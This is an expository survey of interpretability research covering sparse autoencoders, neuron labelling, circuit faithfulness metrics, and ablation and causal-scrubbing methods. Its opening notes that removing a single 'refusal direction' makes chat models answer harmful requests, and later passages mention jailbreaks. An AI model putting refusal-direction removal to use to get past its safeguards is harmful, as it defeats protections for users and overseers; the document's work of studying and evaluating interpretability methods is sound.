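Chat models tend to have a single direction in their activations that controls whether they refuse, and a model often answers harmful requests once researchers remove that direction. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tried to write this direction as a sum of a few autoencoder features in a small Qwen chat model. An autoencoder trained on the Pile, which is mostly web text, did this badly. One trained on chat conversations needed fewer features, and they were easier to interpret and better at steering the model away from refusing. Both autoencoders were used to describe the same refusal direction, so the difference came from the text they were trained on.

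Goodfire also got its most useful features for chat from chat data. It guesses that many of the features that shape a chat model's answers are active on the special tokens that structure a conversation. Web pages don't contain those tokens, so training an autoencoder on web pages gives it no examples of these features being active.

Mixing many kinds of text did not solve the problem. Goodfire's mixed datasets produced a wider range of features, but many more were rarely or never active, and the features seemed much less useful for changing the model's behaviour. Goodfire suspects that each feature had too few examples. A feature that appears once in a million chat tokens would appear about 100 times in 100 million tokens of chat, but only about ten times if chat made up a tenth of those tokens. If features become readable before they become accurate, as Goodfire also suspects, a researcher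 could easily find a sensible label for a feature that isn't yet accurate.

This makes the absence of a feature weak evidence for a safety claim. An autoencoder may lack a refusal feature only because it was trained on the wrong text.

### Features of the activations, features of the model

Better training data would help with missing features, but it might not solve a problem that researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raised in January 2025. They distinguished features of the activations, which give the shortest description of the values that appear in a layer, from features of the model, which the model's own computation uses. A diagram of the whole computation in terms of features of the model has as few connections as possible. The researchers argued that methods which study each layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations, and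 that these can differ a great deal from features of the model.

Suppose a layer rotates points in a plane, and every input in the data lies on a complicated curve. An autoencoder can approximate the curve with, say, 100 short segments, using one feature for each. On the layer's output, it would find the same 100 segments, rotated. A transcoder would connect each segment to its rotated copy. A researcher would then have 100 features and 100 connections to explain a layer that has four weights and applies the same rotation to every point. Apollo agreed when a reader pointed out that transcoders share this problem.

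Something like this happens in GPT-2 small. The input to the first layer includes each token's position in the text, and the positions lie along a curve. Apollo reports that autoencoders trained on this input find a set of features that divide up the curve. The model may well divide it differently, for instance into fewer pieces overall but finer ones where a later layer depends on precise positions.

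Apollo's other main example has four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so the model's features are blue, red, square and circle. Suppose each feature has a direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. A blue square is then the sum of two directions and has length √2, or about 1.41. We ignore the autoencoder's constants here, which have to suit every other activation too.

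| Dictionary | Entries | Active on a blue square | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four objects | 4 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Two colours and two shapes | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both dictionaries reproduce every activation perfectly. The dictionary with the four objects has a lower sparsity penalty, so training selects it, even though the model never treats "blue square" as a unit.

Autoencoders don't always merge features in this way. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary of colour-shape pairs would need 100 entries, while a dictionary of separate colours and shapes would need only 20. A small dictionary might not have room for the pairs. If three colours and three shapes could be present together in any combination, the dictionary of pairs would have nine active features and the dictionary of separate properties only six. Apollo accepts this, but points out that the model might not use the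 shorter description. The model could store pairs because a later computation needs them.

Computation also leaves structure in the activations that later layers don't use. Apollo's example is a layer whose ten neurons together approximate x². The next layer uses only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, which can't be identified from the activations alone. A smaller version has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose sum is the absolute value of x. Only one of them is active at a time, so an autoencoder finds one feature for positive numbers and another for negative ones. But the next layer uses only the sum, which is the same for 3 and −3.

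### Can an intervention settle it?

Several readers thought researchers could solve these problems by testing each feature. If changing a feature while the model runs has the expected effect on its output, the model evidently uses it. This test would catch structure that the model ignores altogether. But Apollo asked how anyone would know what the ideal effect is, or tell a true feature from a direction close to it. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, pushing the activations by 10 along the wrong one also moves them by 9 along the right one. Likewise, adding the "red square" feature would make the model act as though it had seen something red and something square, so the feature would pass the test.

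Another reader doubted that merging red and square is a mistake. The reader argued that an explanation only has to translate the model's computation into terms people understand, since the model does not compute in English words. Someone who wants the effect of redness can add up the effects of red squares and red circles.

That works as long as the data contain every combination. Suppose the autoencoder's training data have no blue circles, so its dictionary has three entries. A blue circle equals a blue square plus a red circle minus a red square, but the autoencoder cannot subtract, because ReLU rules out negative strengths. The closest it can get is half a blue square plus half a red circle, which gives equal amounts of all four properties and loses half of the activation's squared length. The model itself can still handle blue circles, because it reads colour and shape separately. The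 merged features would describe its usual behaviour adequately but fail on unusual inputs.

The remaining reply was to choose features by their effect on later layers. In the absolute-value example, the output rises by 1 for each unit added to either neuron, so the gradient, which measures this sensitivity, identifies their sum as the feature. Apollo likes this approach but thinks that using it concedes the argument, since if finding the right features requires the later computation, one layer's activations are not enough to find them. Apollo also notes that most of the objections would equally justify using plain neurons as features, because neurons reproduce a layer's activations with no error, and adding enough information about later layers can always repair a poor choice of features.

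Apollo admitted that its examples were not conclusive, and they don't show how often real models behave like this. As remedies, it suggested guessing the structure of the computation in advance, using activations or gradients from several layers, or splitting up the weights directly, an approach now called parameter decomposition.

### Untrained networks score well too

Repeating an analysis on a network that has learned nothing can show how much of the result comes from the data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text for the normal models and for versions with random weights.

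They then automatically scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a language model read examples of text on which the feature was active and wrote an explanation. A scoring model then received the explanation and new examples with certain tokens marked, and judged whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature, which is easy if the explanation is good.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so the word "cat" had no consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance.

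| Version of the model | Weights | Vector for each token | Explanation scores, largest model | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Above chance | More in later layers |
| Randomised, except for token vectors | Random | Learned | Similar to trained | Few in every layer |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random but fixed | Similar to trained | Few in every layer |
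| Control | Learned | New each time | Near chance | Many in every layer |

The control suggests that the high scores come from words recurring in the text. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same token in roughly the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "cat" and a language model can correctly explain that the feature responds to "cat". The explanation deserves its high score, even though the network has learned nothing.

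The last column of the table does differ between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random ones. So training produces different features, but the average explanation score doesn't reflect the difference.

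The overlap is not universal. Random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably worse than trained ones, and earlier studies distinguished trained from random networks in one-layer transformers and chess-playing models. Heap and colleagues also acknowledge that preserving the structure of the input is a simple kind of computation, which the autoencoder may describe faithfully. Even so, a high score alone can't support a claim about what a model has learned.

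Researchers also judge autoencoders by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that x̂ reproduces. Stefan Heimersheim tested this measure in a weekend experiment on the smallest Pythia model, comparing autoencoders with k-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. This amounts to an autoencoder with one active feature at a fixed strength. With as many groups as the autoencoders had features, about 4,000 or 16,000, clustering explained 72 to 87% of the variance. The better autoencoders explained more than 90%, but with many features active at a time. Someone who repeated the test on GPT-2 got about 87% from clustering and 95% from an autoencoder with 32 active features.

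Heimersheim compared autoencoders with clustering. After he corrected an error that had made clustering look better, the two methods fell roughly on one line in a plot of variance explained against the number of active features. He counted this as evidence neither for nor against autoencoders, and did not conclude that they merely sort their training data into clusters. In a first run on random data, clustering explained 70 to 85% of the variance, but he warned readers not to trust that result. If the noise had been spread evenly over the model's 512 dimensions, information theory would have limited 16,000 clusters to explaining about 4% of its variance. Either the random data were concentrated in a few directions, as real activations often are, or the code had a mistake. The experiment does show that explaining 80% of the variance is not impressive by itself, since clustering can do so without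 any assumptions about features.

### Judging a neuron by its strongest examples

Neurons avoid part of this problem because the choice of dataset doesn't affect which neurons a network has, whereas an autoencoder's features depend on the text used to train it. But people still need data to work out what a neuron does, and for years the usual method was to look at the few inputs that activated it most.

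In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model, and often found an obvious theme. When they took the sentences from a different dataset, the same neuron could show a different but equally obvious theme. One cause was that each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A neuron that responds equally to A and B looks like a detector for A in a dataset that doesn't contain B. The top examples are also a tiny sample. If a neuron is active a million times in a dataset, the top 20 are 0.002% of the cases.

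Goodfire tries to correct for this when labelling autoencoder features by showing a language model examples of weak as well as strong activity. The labels were still often poor for some of the most influential features. These features tend to be active on punctuation and special tokens, and the labelling model described the token instead of the information about the context that the model being studied had stored there.

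Researchers moved from neurons to autoencoders partly because such explanations were unstable, and partly because neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they tend to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for the observation that neurons are polysemantic. For example, two features at right angles fit into two neurons without overlap, but if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features.

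### Do most neurons have one main job?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had seen the images that activate it most hundreds of times before asking what they had in common, and decided that the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes lower its activation. If this is right, the old label partly described the photographs, because people saw whole objects in them and named the neuron after those objects.

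Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models multiply two sums together, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron's job can extend to related inputs. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", later detected "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

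Cammarata says the figure depends on what one counts as a job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak responses gives it more jobs. The neuron seemed to have some unrelated jobs too, but it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool didn't show this because it used only the preceding text.

Neel Nanda objected that the essay defines "a single meaning" too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His objection seems partly right to me, because someone determined to find a common thread will usually find one, and that affects any such count.

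The best protection is to check the pattern against something the researcher did not choose. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes an example from the essay, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses. When decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words.

thezvi also warns against reading the move from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The older figure is for GPT-2 XL and the newer one for poles in a much larger, more modern model. The 70% that Hindustan Times reported for GPT-2 XL is a fairer comparison, and with a sample of 500 neurons its margin of error is about four percentage points, though the standard for a single meaning may still have changed.

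Other researchers define a neuron's role by its effects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron adds "John" when a text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is about the Gospel writer. These inputs seem unrelated without that shared output, and an automatic description based on when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

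Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Their method also needs data. They interpret what a neuron adds using the J-lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects the output by averaging over many prompts and positions, as Elie explains in *J-space, open models*.

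*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports the most detailed tests. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. This agrees with Arora and colleagues, who found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. But 2.9% is an average, and if all the damage fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would almost quadruple.

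Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe each neuron and tested whether the descriptions predicted anything. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. These tests are better than asking whether a description sounds plausible, but the first barely penalizes a description for omitting something the neuron rarely responds to. One neuron responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. If tornadoes accounted for 2% of its activity, a description that mentioned only Colorado would lose one percentage point of accuracy in a test with equal numbers of activating and random passages.

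Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results are based on, and suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation that works only on familiar text would not help much with the unexpected behaviour that makes people want interpretability.

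One of the companion paper's experiments goes beyond recorded text. Using only the descriptions, a language model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons respond to most, but weaker evidence that the neurons respond to nothing else. A writer told that a neuron detects Colorado will write about Colorado and is unlikely to mention tornadoes, even if they also activate the neuron. Even a complete description of every neuron would not show what the neurons do together. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is also active.

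## Does an explanation found on one set of inputs hold on another?

Researchers can test whether an explanation holds on other inputs by turning it into a model they can run. For example, if they think only certain parts of a network's computation matter, they can remove the rest and compare what remains with the original network, first on the inputs used to find the explanation and then on new ones.

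### Brackets nested too deeply

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that predict closing brackets. In a string such as "( [ ] { } )", each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The transformers made no mistakes on familiar patterns of opening and closing and almost none on new patterns, but they were right about 75% of the time on more deeply nested strings.

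Their first layer seemed to work out how deeply nested each position is, and their second layer used attention to look back for the latest unmatched bracket at that depth. In attention, each token produces two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and it attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with its query.

Friedman and colleagues recorded the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and simplified them with two common methods. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, so that researchers can keep only a few. Clustering groups the vectors and replaces each with its group's centre. With only four directions kept, the simplified transformer nearly always matched the original's predictions on familiar patterns, but it often differed on new ones, where the original was still almost perfect. Someone who studied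 only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail. Even with eight directions, the simplified transformer failed in many cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded. The method ranks directions by variance, so it can drop a direction along which the keys vary little, even if only that direction distinguishes depth 11 from depth 9. Autoencoders can miss rare features in a similar way. Friedman and colleagues think recording more varied strings might help, but a feature can matter for generalisation and still account for little variance in any dataset.

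They also tried a simplification that needs no data, in which each token gives all its attention to the highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original except on deeply nested strings, where it did slightly better. So a data-free simplification can also mislead, here by making the transformer look more capable than it is.

Friedman and colleagues found the same kind of gap in larger transformers trained on Java code when they simplified one attention head (a separate unit within an attention layer) at a time. The simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, though deeper nesting in the Java code made no clear difference. The gap was small for spaces and keywords and larger for closing brackets and repeated names. Simplifying an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next, cut agreement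 on repeated names to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other languages.

### How researchers score a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers usually keep its activations, replace the activations everywhere else, and see whether the output survives. The most studied circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" in GPT-2. The right answer is "Mary". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how well its score holds up. The score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer "Mary" to "John":

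- logit difference recovered = 100 × [C(Mary) − C(John)] / [M(Mary) − M(John)]

Here C(Mary) is the score, or logit, that "Mary" receives when only the circuit is intact, and M(Mary) is its score in the full model. A result of 100% means "Mary" outscores "John" by as much in the circuit as in the full model, and a negative result means "John" scores higher in the circuit. The researchers who found the circuit reported 87%.

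Miller and colleagues got very different scores by changing details of the test. Replacing individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, and the version closest to the discoverers' hypothesis had a median well above 100%. The choice of replacement values and the order of the names also affected the score, which was higher for "John and Mary … John" than for "Mary and John … John".

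A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. If we average the preferences first, the circuit recovers 2 / 2.25, or 89%. If we calculate each prompt's percentage first, the average is (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. The circuit's discoverers averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores.

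A few individual prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model has almost no preference, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. But scores also varied widely among ordinary prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matched the model on average partly because scores that were too high offset ones that were too low.

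### The worst prompts

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which three published circuits did worst. One was the name circuit. The second predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation, and the third completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year. They combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement activations, making a million pairs for each circuit, and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities that the model and the circuit gave to each possible next token. A divergence of 0 means the probabilities are identical.

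| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the name circuit's average divergence of 5.15 is poor. If the full model were certain of its answer, a divergence that large would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 0.6%. But the test was harsher than earlier ones, which took replacement activations from a sentence that differed only in its names. Here the object and the place could differ too, so some of the divergence may come from putting the wrong object into the sentence.

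The name circuit did especially badly on prompts where someone gave a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. These are ordinary sentences for the task, and the prompts used only eight objects, so the circuit might do even worse with others. The year circuit matched the full model much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the full model's.

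They also worked out how large a sample such a test needs. With 1,049 independent samples, we can be 95% confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. The divergence could still be arbitrarily large on up to 1% of inputs. Their million pairs reused the same 1,000 prompts, so the pairs were not independent, and they advise counting them as only 1,000 samples. Ernst and colleagues' invariant detector went wrong because it did not account for this kind of repetition.

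### Different circuits for rare and common words

When a circuit fails on new prompts, the network may be using a different mechanism there. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing this by extracting a second circuit from the new prompts and comparing the two can be misleading.

The researchers used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence like A B C D … A B C and has to predict D. The rule is the same whichever words stand in for the letters, so they could vary how common the words were without changing the task. They sorted lower-case words into four bands by frequency in the Pile, the Pythia models' training text, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands according to their frequency.

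They extracted circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests the connections between a model's components one at a time. It replaces the activation passing along a connection with its value from a prompt that has random words in place of the repetition, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. They ran ACDC three times in each of five conditions on each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

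The circuits differed by band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Across the five models, this gap ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points, which is small but statistically reliable. Circuits for rare words were also larger in all but the smallest model. Someone comparing the diagrams could easily conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

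Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the effect of these differences by starting with the connections that all five conditions shared and adding those specific to a single band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the other bands. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by about one point. This suggests that the added connections were not specialised for their band, since connections specialised for rare words, for example, should have helped much less with common ones.

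Only 1 to 2% of the band-specific connections appeared in all three runs, compared with 57 to 82% of the shared ones. Redundancy probably explains this instability. Suppose a model has two connections and either is enough for the task. ACDC can delete whichever it tests first, because the other still works, but it then has to keep the other. Where several routes are nearly equal, a small change in wording can determine which one ACDC keeps. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the fully shared ones lacked.

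The researchers also moved activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output matched the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But they made the swap at the layer where it worked best, which was late in the network and in two models was the last layer. The answer is largely determined by that point, so the swap shows that the model stores answers in the same form across bands but gives less evidence about how it computes them.

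Bayat Makou and colleagues separately tested whether the method can detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of them, removing attention damaged the copying and removing the MLPs damaged the recall, so the two rules relied on different parts. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, although mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be less distinct.

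But in the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. Still, a researcher who studied only common words would have found a circuit that failed on more than a quarter of rare-word prompts, even though the model apparently used the same mechanism for both.

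In a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", band-specific connections again helped nearly as much on other bands as on their own. But the circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and in four of the five models the circuits for common words now transferred better.

The way researchers score circuits can hide this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a component if the circuit uses any of them. This scoring made the connections shared by all five conditions appear 22 percentage points more accurate in the smallest model and 85 points more accurate in the largest.

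Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and testing each circuit on the other's inputs before concluding that two mechanisms differ. They also cite a study in which the same attention head kept its role in the name task but carried different signals for different prompt templates, so shared parts don't prove a shared computation. Most circuit studies cover a single model, although findings can change with the random seed, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*.

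### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

Researchers can check every circuit in a small enough network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They listed all the possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

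They also tested two algorithms that the network might be using:

- Check whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one is 0, and output 1 if both are true.
- Check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

The algorithms always give the same answer but compute different intermediate results. When both inputs are 1, for example, the first algorithm's checks come out true and false, while the second's both come out false. Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that could hold the results of these checks and tested them by intervention. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match their checks to neurons without any errors.

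Méloux and colleagues accept that any of these explanations may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict what the network does. But agreement on the four basic inputs of XOR is little evidence of agreement on other inputs.

Testing circuits on more inputs doesn't necessarily show which one best explains a network. In a 2026 experiment on an even smaller XOR network, researchers compared circuits that were perfect on the four XOR inputs. They added noise and then multiplied the inputs, for instance turning (0, 1) into (0, 10), far outside the training data, but they still couldn't tell the two best circuits apart. When they trained the network without noise, its circuits differed more, but one did better on noisy inputs and another on enlarged ones. Under noise, some circuits computed XOR better than the whole network did, which counts against them as explanations because an explanation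 should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar prompts

There is also good evidence that explanations can be useful on new inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used known mechanisms to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer incorrectly. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. On ordinary prompts, it compares the price with each bound and combines the results. The researchers searched its activations for the directions that hold these intermediate results. They tested the directions by copying the values along them from one prompt to another and checking that the answer changed as it should if the model works this way.

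To predict whether the model would answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly, they copied the prompt's values along these directions into runs on several prompts the model had answered correctly. They expected the model to be right on the unfamiliar prompt if the copied values reliably produced the answer the mechanism predicts. Otherwise, the model had probably failed to compute the intermediate result, and they expected a mistake. They called this method counterfactual simulation and compared it with two simpler ones: the model's own confidence, and a probe trained to predict correctness from activations at the end of the prompt.

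The table shows five of the ten changes they tested. The last three columns give each method's AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For confidence, the table gives the AUC of the best of the four versions they tried.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
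| Name sentences, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Instruction following, greater length | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. In the price task, the probe did better than counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts, at 0.96 against 0.91. After a change of currency symbol, however, the probe fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86. Many places in the model could be used to predict correctness on familiar prompts, but few remained predictive on unfamiliar ones. The few that did tended to be places where an intervention changed the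 answer.

Some activations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

Counterfactual simulation also requires some knowledge of the model's mechanism. For the multiple-choice exam, which covers subjects from law to algebra, Huang and colleagues knew little beyond the fact that the model picks an option, and on familiar questions the method predicted correctness no better than the model's confidence did. The researchers also tested only changes that left the task the same, but the task may change in a real deployment. With an AUC of 0.86, the method still ranks an incorrect answer above a correct one 14% of the time.

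The approach is promising because it checks on each new prompt whether the mechanism is still working, instead of assuming that the explanation holds. This helps catch failures as they arise, but the model has to run on the prompt first, so the method can't show in advance that no prompt will cause a failure.

### How far a claim can go

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* (not the Biderman and colleagues paper with the same short title) that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because researchers claim more than their causal evidence supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question. Questions on the lowest rung are about whether two things occur together, those on the middle rung are about whether changing the first changes the second, and those on the highest are about what would have happened in a particular case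 if something had been different. Evidence from one rung can't establish a claim on a higher one.

Refusal is the main example. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse, that layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, they affect refusal on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that they are the only mechanism for refusal, or that the effect will hold for a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards. A change that would have made the model refuse one successful jailbreak may not make it refuse the next.

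The same reasoning applies to circuits. If a behaviour disappears when a circuit is removed, that shows the removal had an effect on those prompts. It doesn't show that the circuit is unique, and the 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found are a good reason not to assume it is.

Joshi and colleagues consider most claims on the highest rung unverifiable without specially controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for single prompts. A researcher can run a network on the same prompt again, change one activation and see what happens, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment. It is harder to know which other prompts the result applies to.

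Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. If every positive review in the data is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, a direction that separates them could represent sentiment, topic or a mixture of both. Similarly, the toy network with two identical inputs could have been using either one. A few negative film reviews might help distinguish the explanations, but more reviews of the same kind as those in the data won't.

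## Should a network's parts be tested with typical, random or worst-case changes?

To find out whether a part of a network matters, researchers replace its output with another value and see whether the network's output changes. They need a replacement because later layers must have a number to multiply by their weights. Which value they choose can determine whether the part appears to matter.

### What to put in the gap

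Write a(x) for a part's activation on input x. There are three usual replacements:

- zero ablation: replace a(x) with 0
- mean ablation: replace a(x) with E[a(x′)], the average over inputs x′ drawn from D
- resample ablation: replace a(x) with a(x′), the part's activation on one other input x′ drawn from D

Each ablation method assumes a distribution of replacement values. Zero ablation puts all the probability on zero, mean ablation puts it all on the average, and resampling uses the values the network produces on inputs from the distribution D. Even zero ablation depends on D in one respect, because researchers average the damage over inputs drawn from it.

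Suppose a part outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next layer squares that output, so the result is always 1. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, and so does mean ablation, because +1 and −1 average to 0. Both change the result to 0, so the part looks essential. Resampling can only flip the output's sign, which leaves the result at 1, so the part looks irrelevant. The result depends on the size of the part's output but not on its sign.

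Zero and the mean are both off-distribution in this example, because the part never outputs 0. Resampled values are ordinary for the part, but they may not fit the rest of the network. If one part has its activation from a French sentence while the rest of the network processes an English one, the combination may never occur naturally.

Zero ablation can also miss a part that matters. Suppose developers trained a network with dropout, which switches off random parts during training, and the network learned to use part C whenever part B outputs zero. If we set B to zero, the network uses C instead and its output barely changes, so B looks useless. Resampling B replaces its value with a plausible but wrong one, which doesn't trigger the
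switch to C, so the network's output gets worse.

### Swapping inputs that should be interchangeable

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built resampling into a general test of explanations called causal scrubbing. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes the explanation as a simplified diagram of the computation, and states what information each part of the network carries.
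2. For each part, two inputs count as interchangeable if they agree on that information. If a part supposedly carries nothing relevant, all inputs are interchangeable for it.
3. The test draws an input x from D and works backwards from the output. For each part that feeds into the output, it draws another input that is interchangeable with x for that part. It then does the same for the parts that feed into that one, and so on back to the start of the network.
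4. The network computes its output from this patchwork of activations. If the explanation is right, the average loss over many repetitions should be about the same as before.

Suppose a researcher thinks that one attention head carries information only about whether the subject of a sentence is plural. To test this on "The keys to the cabinet", the researcher can replace the head's activation with the one from "The dogs near the fence". Both subjects are plural, so the model should still predict "are". If its prediction gets worse, the head was carrying other information that mattered.

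Redwood scored explanations by the percentage of loss recovered:

- 100 × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

Here L_random is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. If the model's loss is 3, the scrubbed loss is 3.6 and the random loss is 9, the explanation recovers (9 − 3.6) / (9 − 3), or 90%.

An explanation can score 100% and still be wrong about individual inputs, because the score compares averages. Redwood chose averages because matching the whole distribution of outputs would also require explaining the model's noise. But that noise can matter for safety. In a network with superposition, a researcher can describe each feature separately and treat the interference between them as unexplained noise. The test then replaces the interference on each input with interference from other, randomly chosen inputs. This keeps the average loss roughly the same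 but moves the errors to different inputs, so the explanation passes without predicting which inputs the model gets wrong.

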